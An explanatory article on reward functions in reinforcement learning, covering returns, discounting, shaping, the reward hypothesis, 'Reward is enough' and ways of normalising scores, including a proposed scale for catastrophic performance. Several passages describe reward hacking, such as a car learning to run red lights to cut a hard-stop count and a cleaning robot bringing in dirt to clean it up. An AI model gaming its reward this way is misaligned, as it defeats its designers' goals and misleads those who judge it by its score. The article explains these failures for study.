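# Reward functions as a measure of AI performance and a means of control

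## The basic terms of reward and performance measurement

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number, called a reward, to each step an AI system takes. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a reward, and changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. Game-playing programs, robots and language models have all learned this way. The total also serves as a score for comparing systems on the same task, with a higher total indicating better performance.

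Reward functions are attractive because one written function might both define good performance and determine what training pushes a system towards. Judging whether it can do both requires separating three meanings of "score": the number that trains a system, the number an observer gives it afterwards, and the system's own forecast of how well it will do.

### From a policy to a score

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions based on what it has observed. In the simplest mathematical setting, it takes the current situation, or state, and returns a probability for each available action. Two otherwise identical cars have different policies if one brakes at amber lights and the other speeds up.

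Let a policy run from start to finish and it leaves a trajectory, τ: the sequence of states and actions s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on up to a final state. The reward function R takes a state, the action and the state that follows, and gives a number. The return G is the sum of those numbers:

G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … + R(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}, s_T)

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses a driving task with three possible trajectories. A car that drives safely earns a return of 10, one that stays parked earns 0, and one that crashes earns −50. Each return is the total reward for a whole drive, and many reward functions would produce these totals. One could give 10 on arrival, −50 at a collision and 0 otherwise. Another could give 1 for each tenth of the route. A car that crashes halfway would by then have collected 5, so the collision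 would need a reward of −55 to bring the total to −50. Both functions produce the same returns, though they give quite different feedback during the drive.

A single policy can produce a safe drive on Monday and a crash on Tuesday, because traffic varies and the policy may itself choose partly at random. A score for the policy therefore has to average over drives. That average is the expected return, J:

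J(π) = E[G(τ)]

Here π is the policy and E is the average over the trajectories it produces, each weighted by its probability. Take a policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes once:

J = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 9 − 5 = 4

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) states that if J, the expected return, is higher for policy A than for policy B, then A is better according to J. If a car that always arrives scores 10 and a car that always crashes scores −50, a car that arrives on nine trips in ten and crashes on the other scores 4. J therefore ranks it above a car that never leaves the kerb, which scores 0.

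Most people would rank those two the other way round. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, work through the same numbers and mark the result as a mismatch with the human ordering. One can test directly how much risk a reward function tolerates. The arithmetic is correct, but the values that went into it are the problem. If the penalty for a crash is 100 instead of 50, the same policy scores 9 − 10 = −1, below the parked car, though the driving has not changed. A different definition of J will typically give a different ranking and a different best policy, so a learning algorithm will generally end up with different behaviour.

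Testers can't observe J directly, but the mean return over a sample of drives is an unbiased estimate of it. An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value. A car that avoids crashing on nine in ten drives has about a 35% chance of completing ten test drives without a crash (0.9^10), and a tester who saw only those drives would report a score of 10 when the true score is 4. Even with a hundred drives, the standard error is 1.8.

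### Discounting

Many definitions of the return multiply later rewards by a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. Writing r₀ for the first reward, r₁ for the next and so on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy's book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives two reasons for discounting future rewards by a factor γ per step. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end, as long as γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. One can also read 1 − γ as the assumed probability that the interaction ends at each step.

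Discounting can change how policies rank. Suppose a safe drive takes 200 steps and earns its reward of 10 at the end, while a crash comes halfway, at step 100. With γ at 0.99, the arrival is worth about 1.3 at the start, and the crash about −18.3. The car that arrives safely nine times in ten now scores roughly −0.6 and falls below the parked car. The rewards themselves haven't changed, but discounting shrinks the crash penalty less because the crash comes earlier than the arrival.

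For this reason, Muslimani and colleagues treat a ranking as determined by a reward function and a discount factor together. Knox and colleagues do not discount when calculating returns for driving, because the plain sum is generally considered correct for tasks that end. Nearly all the driving papers they reviewed do discount, because it helps deep reinforcement learning algorithms learn. The scores of 10, 0, −50 and 4 are plain sums.

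### Neighbouring terms

Researchers in several fields arrived at much the same idea but gave it different names. Knox and colleagues compiled a table of the equivalent terms, which Knox also uses in the slides. An outline of the table follows.

| Field | Score for a whole trajectory | Score for one step |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | return | reward |
| Control theory and motion planning | cost, with the sign reversed | cost, with the sign reversed |
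| Utility theory | utility | no matching term |
| Evolutionary algorithms | fitness | no matching term |
| Optimisation | objective function | no matching term |

Cost is the easiest term to translate because it is reward with the sign reversed. Control engineers, who call the environment the plant and the decision-maker the controller, minimise cost where others maximise reward. The three drives would have costs of −10, 0 and 50, so the first is the best.

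A utility function scores an outcome as a whole. The figures 10, 0 and −50 are utilities even before anyone spreads them over the steps of a drive, and J is then the expected utility. The entry in the last column is blank because a score for whole outcomes does not always break down into a reward for each step.

Fitness, the score an evolutionary algorithm uses to select which candidates to keep, may be only the mean return over the trials the researcher ran. The car that succeeds on nine drives in ten would have a fitness of 10 after ten lucky drives, even though its J is 4. "Objective function" strictly refers to J, the average return that the optimiser is meant to raise, not to the return of a single run.

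A value estimate is a prediction in the same units as reward. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy, and J is the average value of the starting states. Suppose that all the nine-in-ten car's crashes happen at one junction. The value is 4 before the junction and rises to 10 just beyond it because the car can no longer crash, even though it has received no reward yet.

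A learning system does not know these values and has to forecast them. A common way of improving the forecast V(s) for a state s, after a step that brings reward r and leads to state s′, is to move it a small fraction η of the way towards what the step revealed:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

If η is 0.1, there is no discounting, and the forecast before the junction starts at 4, a clear passage moves it to 4 + 0.1 × (10 − 4) = 4.6. A crash moves it to 4 + 0.1 × (−50 − 4) = −1.4. With nine clear passages for every crash, nine rises of 0.6 balance one fall of 5.4, so the average change from 4 is zero. A system that forecast 9 at the same spot would be wrong, and the higher forecast would not in itself raise J, because a forecast can affect J only by changing which actions the system takes.

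### The performance measure and the signal

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook (1995), defines an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and a performance measure as the criteria that determine how successful an agent is. "Outside observers" set the measure, an approach that became standard. Asking the agent how happy it is with its own work would not do, because some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves. A later edition is more explicit that the measure evaluates states of the environment. If it evaluated the agent's opinion instead, an agent could achieve perfect rationality just by believing that it had done perfectly.

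An agent need not contain its performance measure. Russell and Norvig give the example of a calculator's square-root function, which performs very well by the standard of accuracy but contains no explicit knowledge of that standard. A reward signal, however, has to reach the learning process. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* illustrates this with an automated taxi whose passengers, badly shaken by the ride, leave no tip. The taxi can learn from this that violent manoeuvres are a mistake only if an external standard counts the missing tip as a loss. Reward, on this account, is the part of the incoming information that the standard identifies as direct feedback.

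The measure and the signal can therefore differ. A passenger may tip out of politeness after a rough ride or forget to tip after a comfortable one. Similarly, suppose the car's collision sensor misses half of all crashes and records each as an uneventful stop worth 0. A roadside observer would still give the car that avoids a crash nine times in ten an average score of 4. The signal that reaches the car would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 6.5 for the same driving.

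A performance measure applied by an outside observer can still be a bad one. For a vacuum-cleaning robot, Russell and Norvig first propose measuring the amount of dirt cleaned up in an eight-hour shift, then warn in a footnote that a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* suggests awarding a point for each clean square at each moment. As a general rule, it advises basing the measure on what one wants in the environment rather than on how one thinks the agent should behave.

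"Evaluation metric" is the loosest of these terms and covers any score that someone uses to judge a system, whether or not the system trains on it. Expected return, collisions per kilometre and the share of trips completed can all serve as evaluation metrics. Each omits different information. For example, the share of trips completed is 90% for the nine-in-ten car but zero for both the parked car and the car that always crashes, although the last two differ by 50 points of return.

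### True, proxy and shaping reward

The true reward ranks behaviour exactly as the designer or the stakeholders would. Usually nobody has written it down. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, vehicle wear, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Someone would have to measure all of these and combine them into a single number. Whose interests count, and how much, also varies by region and manufacturer.

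Designers train on a proxy reward, the one they have written down or learned from data. (For language models, the proxy is often a second model that predicts human judgements.) The scores 10, 0 and −50 are a proxy of this kind. They leave out fuel and comfort, and their ranking is also wrong if the stakeholders would rather keep a car parked than let it crash one time in ten.

Shaping reward has another purpose, which is to make learning easier. Much of what makes a drive good or bad becomes clear only at the end, so a learning algorithm has little information about which of several thousand small steering movements helped. Designers therefore add hints in the form of extra rewards along the way, and the system receives the sum of these and the original reward. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it over and over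 instead of trying to win. A bonus can also distort the driving example. If a car earns an extra 0.1 for every second near the centre of the lane, one that crashes after ten minutes of tidy driving collects 60 − 50 = 10, well above the parked car's total. Some forms of shaping provably preserve the ranking of policies, but a bonus that a designer picks by intuition carries no such guarantee.

In principle, a proxy is an attempt to state the goal, possibly a poor one, while a shaping term is only an aid to learning. In practice the two get mixed together, and Knox remarks that most reinforcement learning problems have only one reward function, which already includes the shaping. Of 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 used shaping, for instance by rewarding a car for staying near the lane centre or for not changing lanes.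 They examined eight of the 13 in detail, and none explicitly separated its shaping reward from its true reward.

Only three of the eight papers reported the return, which their policies were trained to maximise, and most compared policies on other metrics. Those metrics may well be closer to what people want from a car. But if a trained car keeps crashing and the paper does not report its return, a reader cannot tell whether the algorithm failed to maximise the reward or maximised a reward function that favoured crashing. Knox recommends writing an unshaped reward first, adding any shaping as a separate function, and plotting both returns during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the unshaped return falls, the shaping has started to work against the task.

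## The case for using one function to measure and to steer

If a driving reward gives 10 for an arrival and −50 for a crash, anyone can work out how much risk it allows, even if that risk is too high. The car should set off whenever its chance of crashing is below one in six, because at one in six the expected gain (5/6 × 10) equals the expected loss (1/6 × 50). A safety engineer who wants the car to stay parked unless the risk is below one in 10,000 can calculate that the penalty has to be 99,990. If the car had learned by copying human drivers, the engineer would have no such number to adjust, since nobody wrote down how those drivers trade speed against risk.

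Expected return, J, also lets us compare any two cars. Each has a single score, so one ranks higher or they tie, and the ranking can't be circular. With separate metrics, if one car has fewer collisions and the other completes more trips, somebody still has to decide which matters more. A designer who writes a reward makes that decision in advance, and others can object to it.

Testers can then estimate progress. Suppose a developer has a car that crashes on one drive in ten (J = 4) and a new version that crashes on one in 20 (J = 7). Returns vary so much from drive to drive that the developer needs about 220 drives with each car for the expected gap of 3 to equal two standard errors. The developer therefore knows in advance that the comparison will involve about 33 crashes, which is a good reason to use a simulator.

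Perhaps the biggest attraction is that the designer needs to know what success is, but not how to achieve it. A chess program can receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Adding points for captured pieces would build in a theory of how to win, with the same risk as the soccer player's bonus for touching the ball. Sometimes the designer can recognise success but can't define it. *Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021) notes that a person can supply the reward directly for such "I'll know it when I see it" goals, for example with a thumbs-up.

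### How a measurement becomes a means of control

A score can improve behaviour through two repeated steps. Policy evaluation calculates the value of each state under the current policy. Policy improvement then changes the policy to take the action in each state that looks best according to those values.

Suppose a car can leave a depot by the ring road, which is worth 6 on average, or by the road through town, which leads to a fork. Driving straight on at the fork takes the car through a junction where it crashes one time in ten, so that branch is worth 4. The other branch is a detour that always ends in a safe arrival but reduces the value by 2 because it takes longer, so it is worth 8. The initial policy is to take the ring road and, if the car ever reaches the fork, to drive straight on.

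| Round | Value of the fork | Change at the fork | Change at the depot | J after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | switch to the detour (8 beats 4) | none (6 beats 4) | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | none | switch to the town road (8 beats 6) | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | none | none | 8 |

The first round doesn't raise J, because a car on the ring road never reaches the fork. But it corrects the value of the fork, which makes the town road worth taking in the second round. The third round changes nothing, so the loop stops.

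For a task with a finite number of states and actions, and with exact values, mathematicians have proved that no round lowers the value of any state and that the loop ends at a best policy. It can do so without scoring every policy separately. A map with 20 such forks already has about a million policies. At the end, every state satisfies the equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

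V(s) = max over actions a of E[r + γV(s′)]

The value of a state is the reward for the best available action plus the discounted value of the state that follows, averaged over the possible outcomes. At the fork, the options are worth 4 and 8, so the value is 8.

Calculating exact values requires knowing how likely each action is to lead to each state. A learning system usually has to estimate values from its own experience, and a car that always takes the ring road will never learn that the fork has a value of 8. Learning algorithms therefore sometimes try actions that look worse. In large tasks they also store values approximately, usually in a neural network. The guarantee holds only for the ideal loop with exact values, because an "improvement" based on a wrong estimate can make the policy worse.

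Many systems, language models among them, adjust the probabilities of actions more directly. Take two actions, A and B, each with a preference h that determines its probability:

p(A) = e^{h(A)} / (e^{h(A)} + e^{h(B)})

Both preferences start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5. The system happens to choose A and earns a reward of 1. The learning rule compares this with a baseline, here an average past reward of 0.5, and finds that A did better than usual by 0.5. With a step size of 1, it updates both preferences:

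h(A) = 0 + 1 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25

h(B) = 0 − 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = −0.25

The new probability of A is e^{0.25} / (e^{0.25} + e^{−0.25}), or about 0.62.

Suppose that B always earns 0. If the system had chosen B, its reward would have been 0.5 below the baseline, and the rule would have lowered B's preference and raised A's by the same amounts as before. Either way, the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.62. J equals that probability, because A earns 1 and B earns 0, so J rises by the same amount. More generally, the average step under this rule follows the gradient of J, the direction in which small changes to the preferences raise J fastest. Training therefore increases the same score that is used to compare policies.

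The rule receives only a number, so a 1 from a faulty sensor would have raised A to 0.62 just the same.

### From control engineering to the reward hypothesis

Control engineers used one function both to measure a system's performance and to steer it before reinforcement learning had a name. In the 1950s, Bellman developed dynamic programming, a family of methods that solve decision problems using the values of states. Bernhard and Deschamps (2017) recount in *Kalman on dynamics and control* that, under its influence, engineers increasingly optimised directly over the equations that describe how a system changes over time. Rudolf Kalman's 1960 paper gave the classic example, the linear-quadratic problem. Kalman dated the problem's modern form to work by Wiener and Hall in about 1943, but the earlier solutions did not easily lead to efficient algorithms, especially for systems with several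 inputs and outputs.

Kalman looked for the control law that minimises a "performance index", a weighted sum of the squared deviations of the system's outputs over time, the squared control effort and the squared deviation at the end. "Linear" refers to how the system responds and "quadratic" to the squares. The solution is a simple feedback rule that sets the control at each moment by applying a fixed calculation to the current state.

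In a simple discrete-time example, one constant determines both the best possible score and the rule that achieves it. Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane, in metres. Each second the car shifts sideways by u, so its next position is x + u, and it receives a penalty of x² + u². If the car starts one metre off centre and corrects the whole error at once, its total penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If it halves the error every second, the total is 1.67. The best rule removes about 62% of the error each second, for a total of 1.62. The constant is P ≈ 1.618. The lowest possible total penalty from a starting distance x is P times x², and the share of the error to remove each second is P/(1 + P). Kalman's general solution has the same structure, with a matrix in place of the constant.

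The best rule depends heavily on the weights. For the same car and road, if the weight on sideways movement is ten times as large, P rises to 3.70 and the best rule removes only 27% of the error each second.

Engineers soon put the theory into practice. Bernhard and Deschamps report that the Apollo lunar landing programme, which began at about the same time, used it extensively. But engineers usually judged a controller against their design goals, not by the cost function alone. They would choose the cost function's weights, compute the optimal controller, simulate it, compare the result with those goals, and then change the weights.

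A separate line of work began in 1911, when the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that animals are more likely to repeat responses followed by satisfaction and less likely to repeat those followed by discomfort. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine that would learn in a similar way from pleasure and pain signals. In the early 1960s Donald Michie built a noughts-and-crosses player out of matchboxes, one for each position, with coloured beads for the possible moves. After each game Michie added beads to the boxes used in play or removed some, depending on the result. Unlike Kalman's method, this kind of learning needs no equations for the system under control. Researchers combined the two traditions in the late 1980s to form modern reinforcement learning.

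In 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, turned the field's working assumption into a general claim called the reward hypothesis. It holds that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines this claim in detail. The hypothesis is much broader than Kalman's earlier work, which showed what to do once an engineer had a cost function of a certain form.

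### "Reward is enough" and the evidence for it

Sutton also co-wrote *Reward is enough* with three other DeepMind researchers. Its hypothesis is about intelligence and is easy to confuse with the earlier one about goals. Silver and colleagues propose that perception, language, planning, social skill and the other abilities associated with intelligence can all be understood as serving to maximise reward. They define a reward as an "instantaneous measurement of progress" towards a goal and also as the quantity that the agent maximises, so the same quantity is used for both measurement and control.

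"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel that acts to minimise hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to store them, remember where it put them and mislead rivals about the location. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would similarly need to tell clean utensils from dirty ones and perhaps persuade children to make less mess. On this view, a researcher need not set a separate objective for each ability. In a rich enough environment, an agent needs these abilities to get a high return, and one that is good enough at raising its return will acquire them.

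"Reward is enough" also conjectures that powerful reinforcement learning systems placed in complex environments will in practice develop general intelligence. The paper offers no guarantee of how much experience this would take, and it accepts that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

Their main evidence is Go. Earlier Go programs treated openings, tactics, endgames and the shapes that stones form as separate problems with separate objectives, and researchers struggled to fit the parts together. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, received a reward of 0 on every move until the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It found new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead. Playing safe makes sense under this reward, because a win by half a point earns as much as a win by 50.

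AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version of AlphaZero that played only Go, started from random moves. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, winning 155 and losing 6. Silver and colleagues also cite systems that learned Atari video games from the score, and robot arms that learned to pick up objects from a reward for successful grips. The arms learned to separate objects that lay close together and to try again after a poor grip. In the original experiments, they succeeded on 96% of attempts with objects that had not appeared in training.

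These are favourable cases. The rules of Go define winning, so the designers did not have to worry whether their reward matched the goal. Even so, the training return could not show how good the program had become. AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, and each win for one side was a loss for the other, so the average return over both sides stayed at zero however strong the play. To measure progress, DeepMind could use the same scoring rule as in training, but had to run matches against other opponents.

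The most important evidence since 2021 comes from language models. Silver and colleagues suspected that learning to predict text would not produce the full range of linguistic ability, and expected reward to supply the rest. Developers now routinely train a model first on text and then on problems whose answers a program can check, typically giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a particularly clean example in January 2025, a model called R1-Zero. In the second stage it had no worked solutions to imitate, only rewards for correct answers and for keeping to a set format. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Leading models now solve nearly all problems of that kind.

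This supports the claim that a simple reward can produce complicated behaviour that nobody specified. It is weaker evidence that reward is enough, because R1-Zero began as a model that had already learned to predict an enormous quantity of human writing, and the reward training improved on that. DeepSeek's experiment did not test whether reward training could have reached the same point from random text.

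Herbert Roitblat raises a more basic objection to other evidence in the paper. Writing in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), he complains that Silver and colleagues offer no specific evidence, and keep asserting that reward is enough because the observed solutions are consistent with it. That seems right about the squirrel, since for almost any successful behaviour, one can find a reward that it would maximise. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this, but say they are making a stronger claim, that abilities will arise from rewards that nobody designed to produce them. The squirrel story doesn't test that claim, but AlphaZero supports it in a board game, where it learned openings even though openings were not part of its reward.

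The paper's thesis also does not establish that reward works as a means of control. Silver and colleagues argue that intelligence could emerge from almost any reward in a rich enough world. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this very well, it might need to understand tides, quarry stone, invent new technology, persuade people to help or found a corporation. If they are right, a designer can get a very capable system from a reward that nobody cares about, so the system's capability is not evidence that the reward was a good one. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) goes further, arguing that even if maximising a single number did produce general intelligence, building it that way would greatly increase the likelihood of harm.

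Researchers have kept using rewards while becoming less sure of the general theory. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis as one of the three dogmas, and two of its three authors work at Google DeepMind. Lecture slides from McGill University, also called *Reward is Enough*, present the 2021 paper as a thought experiment and suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title. The slides also discuss whether researchers can come up with the right reward functions at all, and describe this as surprisingly easy under certain circumstances.

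### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case for using one function to measure and to steer depends on five claims:

1. People can rank the behaviour they want from better to worse.
2. A sum of rewards can express that ranking.
3. The reward that somebody writes down, or learns from data, gives the same ranking.
4. The match still holds after a system has changed its behaviour to raise that reward.
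5. A system trained in this way also behaves as intended in situations that did not come up in training.

Outcomes in Go are easy to rank, because a win is better than a loss and the players agree on which is which. Drives on a public road are harder to rank. A passenger who is late for a flight and a parent who lives on the route may each have a clear ranking, but the two rankings can differ and the car needs a single one. Reinforcement learning starts after somebody has chosen that ranking, and provides little guidance on how to choose it.

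Even a clear ranking may be impossible to express as a sum of rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* sets out the conditions a ranking must meet for Sutton's claim to be true, rather than confirming or refuting it. Critics of scalar reward object more fundamentally to reducing several conflicting objectives to one number.

Even if a suitable sum exists, someone still has to find it. A reward can look sensible and still get an important comparison wrong, like the score that placed a car with a one-in-ten crash rate above a parked car. Mathematics is not much help here, because the proof that the evaluation and improvement loop finds the best policy applies to whatever reward the designer put in, whether or not that reward is a good one.

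Training then puts the written reward under pressure that no earlier test can fully reproduce. Suppose a designer measures comfort by counting hard stops. This could work well for ordinary drivers, because those who brake hard less often also tend to give smoother rides. But a car trained to reduce the count might learn to roll through red lights, which researchers call reward hacking. The designer's data contained no drivers who did this, so the measure and the goal agreed on every drive anyone had checked.

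The last claim can fail even when the reward is perfect. Suppose a car trains only in dry weather. Two policies that differ only in whether they slow down on ice would earn the same return in training, so which one the car learns depends on other things, such as the design of the network and the order of the training data. Researchers also disagree about whether training on a reward makes a system pursue that reward or only leaves it with habits that happened to earn it.

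Using a reward function for control depends on more claims than using the same function for measurement. A tester who wants to compare two finished cars on a known set of roads needs only the first three claims, provided that nobody trained either car on the tester's score. A developer who wants to use the score to produce a better car needs all five.

How closely the five claims must hold depends on what one wants to conclude. The modest conclusion is that an explicit reward is useful. It can train systems to do things nobody knows how to program, and it can help people compare them, as long as somebody also checks the results in other ways. For this, the claims need to be only roughly true, for the task in question and for the behaviour the system actually produces. The engineers who adjusted Kalman's weights after looking at a simulation relied only on this modest conclusion. The results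 in Go, robotics and mathematics make it hard to deny.

The strong conclusion is that the reward is a complete measure of performance. A higher J would always mean a better system, and no other evaluation would be needed. This requires the first three claims to hold without exception, even for behaviour no one has thought of yet, and the fourth to hold however hard the system optimises. Two systems with the same score, one clearly better than the other, are enough to refute the conclusion for that reward.

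The successes that support the modest conclusion support the strong one much less. Winning is all that matters in a match between two Go programs, so a reward for wins leaves nothing out. But in mathematics, a reward for correct final answers gives 1 to both a sound derivation and a lucky guess, though a teacher would not give them the same mark.

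## What a reward score tells you and what it leaves undefined

Even when a reward function ranks every drive correctly, its scores don't necessarily measure how much better one drive is than another. The car that crashes one time in ten scores 4 and the car that always arrives scores 10, but that doesn't mean the reliable car is two and a half times as good.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how such numbers can represent a person's preferences between gambles. If the preferences meet a few consistency conditions, there is a utility function whose average puts the gambles in the same order. As *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* restates the result, the preferences determine this function only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. A day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as a day at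 10°C, because the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. But a rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice as large as a rise from 10°C to 20°C on either scale.

Suppose someone doubles every return in the driving example and adds 100. Arriving now scores 120, the nine-in-ten car 108, parking 100 and crashing 0. The ranking is the same, but the reliable car's score is now only 1.11 times that of the nine-in-ten car. The ratio of differences does not change. The drop from parking to crashing is still five times the rise from parking to arriving, at 100 to 20 instead of 50 to 10.

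Because of that factor of five, setting off breaks even when the chance of a crash is one in six. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows that one can express any such ratio in terms of preferences, without mentioning utility. The ratio measures how much risk someone would accept, not necessarily how bad they would feel about a crash.

Adding a constant to the reward for each step can change which run ranks best. Suppose an arrival takes 200 steps, a crash comes at step 100, and a parked car sits still for 300 steps until the run ends. An extra reward of 1 per step would raise their totals from 10, −50 and 0 to 210, 50 and 300, making parking the best option. If a history in which nothing has happened yet has a utility of 0, preferences determine the step reward up to a positive scale factor, so no constant can be added. In a discounted task that never ends, the extra reward doesn't change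 the ranking because every run collects the same extra amount.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers can change step rewards much more freely if the changes cancel out over a run. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a shaping reward F to every move from s to s′:

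F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, an agent might move from A to B to a goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, no discounting, and potentials of 5 at A, 2 at B and 0 at the goal.

| Part of the run | Original reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 2 − 5 = −3 | −3 |
| B to goal | 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −1 |
| Whole trip from A to goal | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| Idling at A until time runs out | 0 | 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |

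The potential of B cancels out, because the system gains it on arrival and loses it on departure. Over T steps, the shaping therefore adds only γ^TΦ(end) − Φ(start) to the return. Both runs start at A and finish in a state with potential 0, so both lose 5. The successful run still scores 1 more than the idle one, but its score is now negative, so you can't tell from the sign of a return whether a run went well.

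The example treats running out of time as a move to an end state with potential 0. If a programmer instead stopped the run at A, idling would score 5 − 5 = 0, more than the successful trip's −4, so a system trained on that version would learn to stand still.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for runs that never end, shaping is guaranteed to preserve a ranking under every choice of potentials only if the behaviours share the same distribution of starting states. On the short path, a system that starts at B and idles until time runs out scores 0 − 2 = −2, which is higher than the −4 for a successful trip from A. A laboratory that tested two robots from different positions and reported shaped returns could easily rank them in the wrong order.

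Potentials of 5, 2 and 0 are a bad hint because they penalize progress. A designer would do better with −2, −1 and 0, so that each step forward earns 1 immediately. Walking to B and back would then earn nothing in total, whereas the soccer player could collect its bonus every time it touched the ball. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses that don't come from a potential.

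*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other change to the reward, apart from positive rescaling, can make a worse policy score highest in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result to all changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

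Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but uses the potentials as its initial value estimates. The potentials are a first guess at how promising each state is, and they add nothing to the description of the goal.

This freedom also makes it hard to infer a reward from behaviour. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem as ill-posed, because several distinct rewards may explain the same expert behaviour.

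### Reference points for a raw score

A reward score is easier to interpret when compared with a reference score. Subtracting one reference score removes the arbitrary constant, and then dividing by the difference between two reference scores removes the arbitrary scale.

Regret is the best achievable J minus the policy's J. If the best car scores 10, the nine-in-ten car has a regret of 6. Doubling the rewards would double the regret to 12, so *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) divides regret by the difference in J between the best and worst policies. Here that difference is 60, so the normalised regret is 0.1 whatever the scale of the rewards.

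The best policy is usually unknown outside small tasks, and normalised regret also depends on the worst one. If the car could also drive into a fuel depot, for a reward of −5,000, the range would grow to 5,010 and the same car's normalised regret would fall to about 0.001, even though it drives no better. Regret also can't distinguish a system that helps less than it could from one that does harm, because a policy can fall well short of the best and still be much better than having no system.

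Another common scale sets 0 at the score of a system that acts at random and 1 at the score of a person:

normalised score = (system − random) / (human − random)

A human-normalised score places a system on a scale where random play is 0 and human performance is 1. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites its use by Mnih and colleagues in DeepMind's 2015 work on Atari games. The measure is convenient for those games but can give absurd results elsewhere. Suppose a car earns −50 for crashing, 0 for staying parked and 10 for arriving. If random steering always ends in a crash and a human driver always arrives, a parked car scores (0 + 50)/(10 + 50), or 83% of human performance. Marklund and colleagues object that random actions barely change some environments and could wreck others, so the zero point means something different in each. The score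 can also become very large where people do little better than chance. If random play scores 100, a person 110 and the system 200, the normalised score is 10, and one such game can dominate an average over many.

### A scale for catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues propose a different pair of reference points, meant to separate a robot that knocks over a vase from one that ruins a city. The baseline value, V∅, is the expected return if nobody deploys the system. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected return of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, the sequence comes from the distribution with the shortest computer program, and it is independent of the true reward. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

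V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

In other words, the system has wiped out at least a share η of the gap between the baseline and the orthogonal value.

The worked example is a grid of 48 by 48 squares, in which the designer wants to be near one square and avoid another. People have already moved the situation towards the good square and will keep doing so. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the position already reached and 3.7 from the improvements people would still make. A sequence unrelated to the designer's wishes is worth 0 on average. A system that scores 3.9 loses half the gap between the baseline and 0, so it is 0.5-catastrophic, while one that scores 7.5 loses about 4% of the gap.

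Marklund and colleagues use the building game Minecraft to explain why the lower reference point should not be the worst possible outcome. A designer with a phobia of spiders might regard a city of giant spider-shaped buildings as the worst result, far worse than no city. Only a malicious system would aim for that, whereas the usual worry about AI is that a system pursues some other goal and destroys what people value along the way. A program of 12 symbols can fill the Minecraft world with random blocks, but it is very unlikely that any program that short could describe a pleasant city or a spider city. The orthogonal value therefore corresponds to losing what people have built.

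This argument is plausible but informal, and it depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest program, though Marklund and colleagues consider such cases pathological. The definition also makes no sense when the baseline is no better than the orthogonal value, as can happen if people's activity has been making things worse.

A more serious limit is that V is an average over everything the designer is uncertain about. Suppose that in the grid example a design has a 90% chance of producing a system worth 9 and a 10% chance of producing one worth 0. The average is 8.1, which is above the baseline, so the design doesn't count as catastrophic to any degree. Yet it has a 10% chance of losing everything people built. Ruling out rare disasters requires looking at the spread of outcomes as well as the average.

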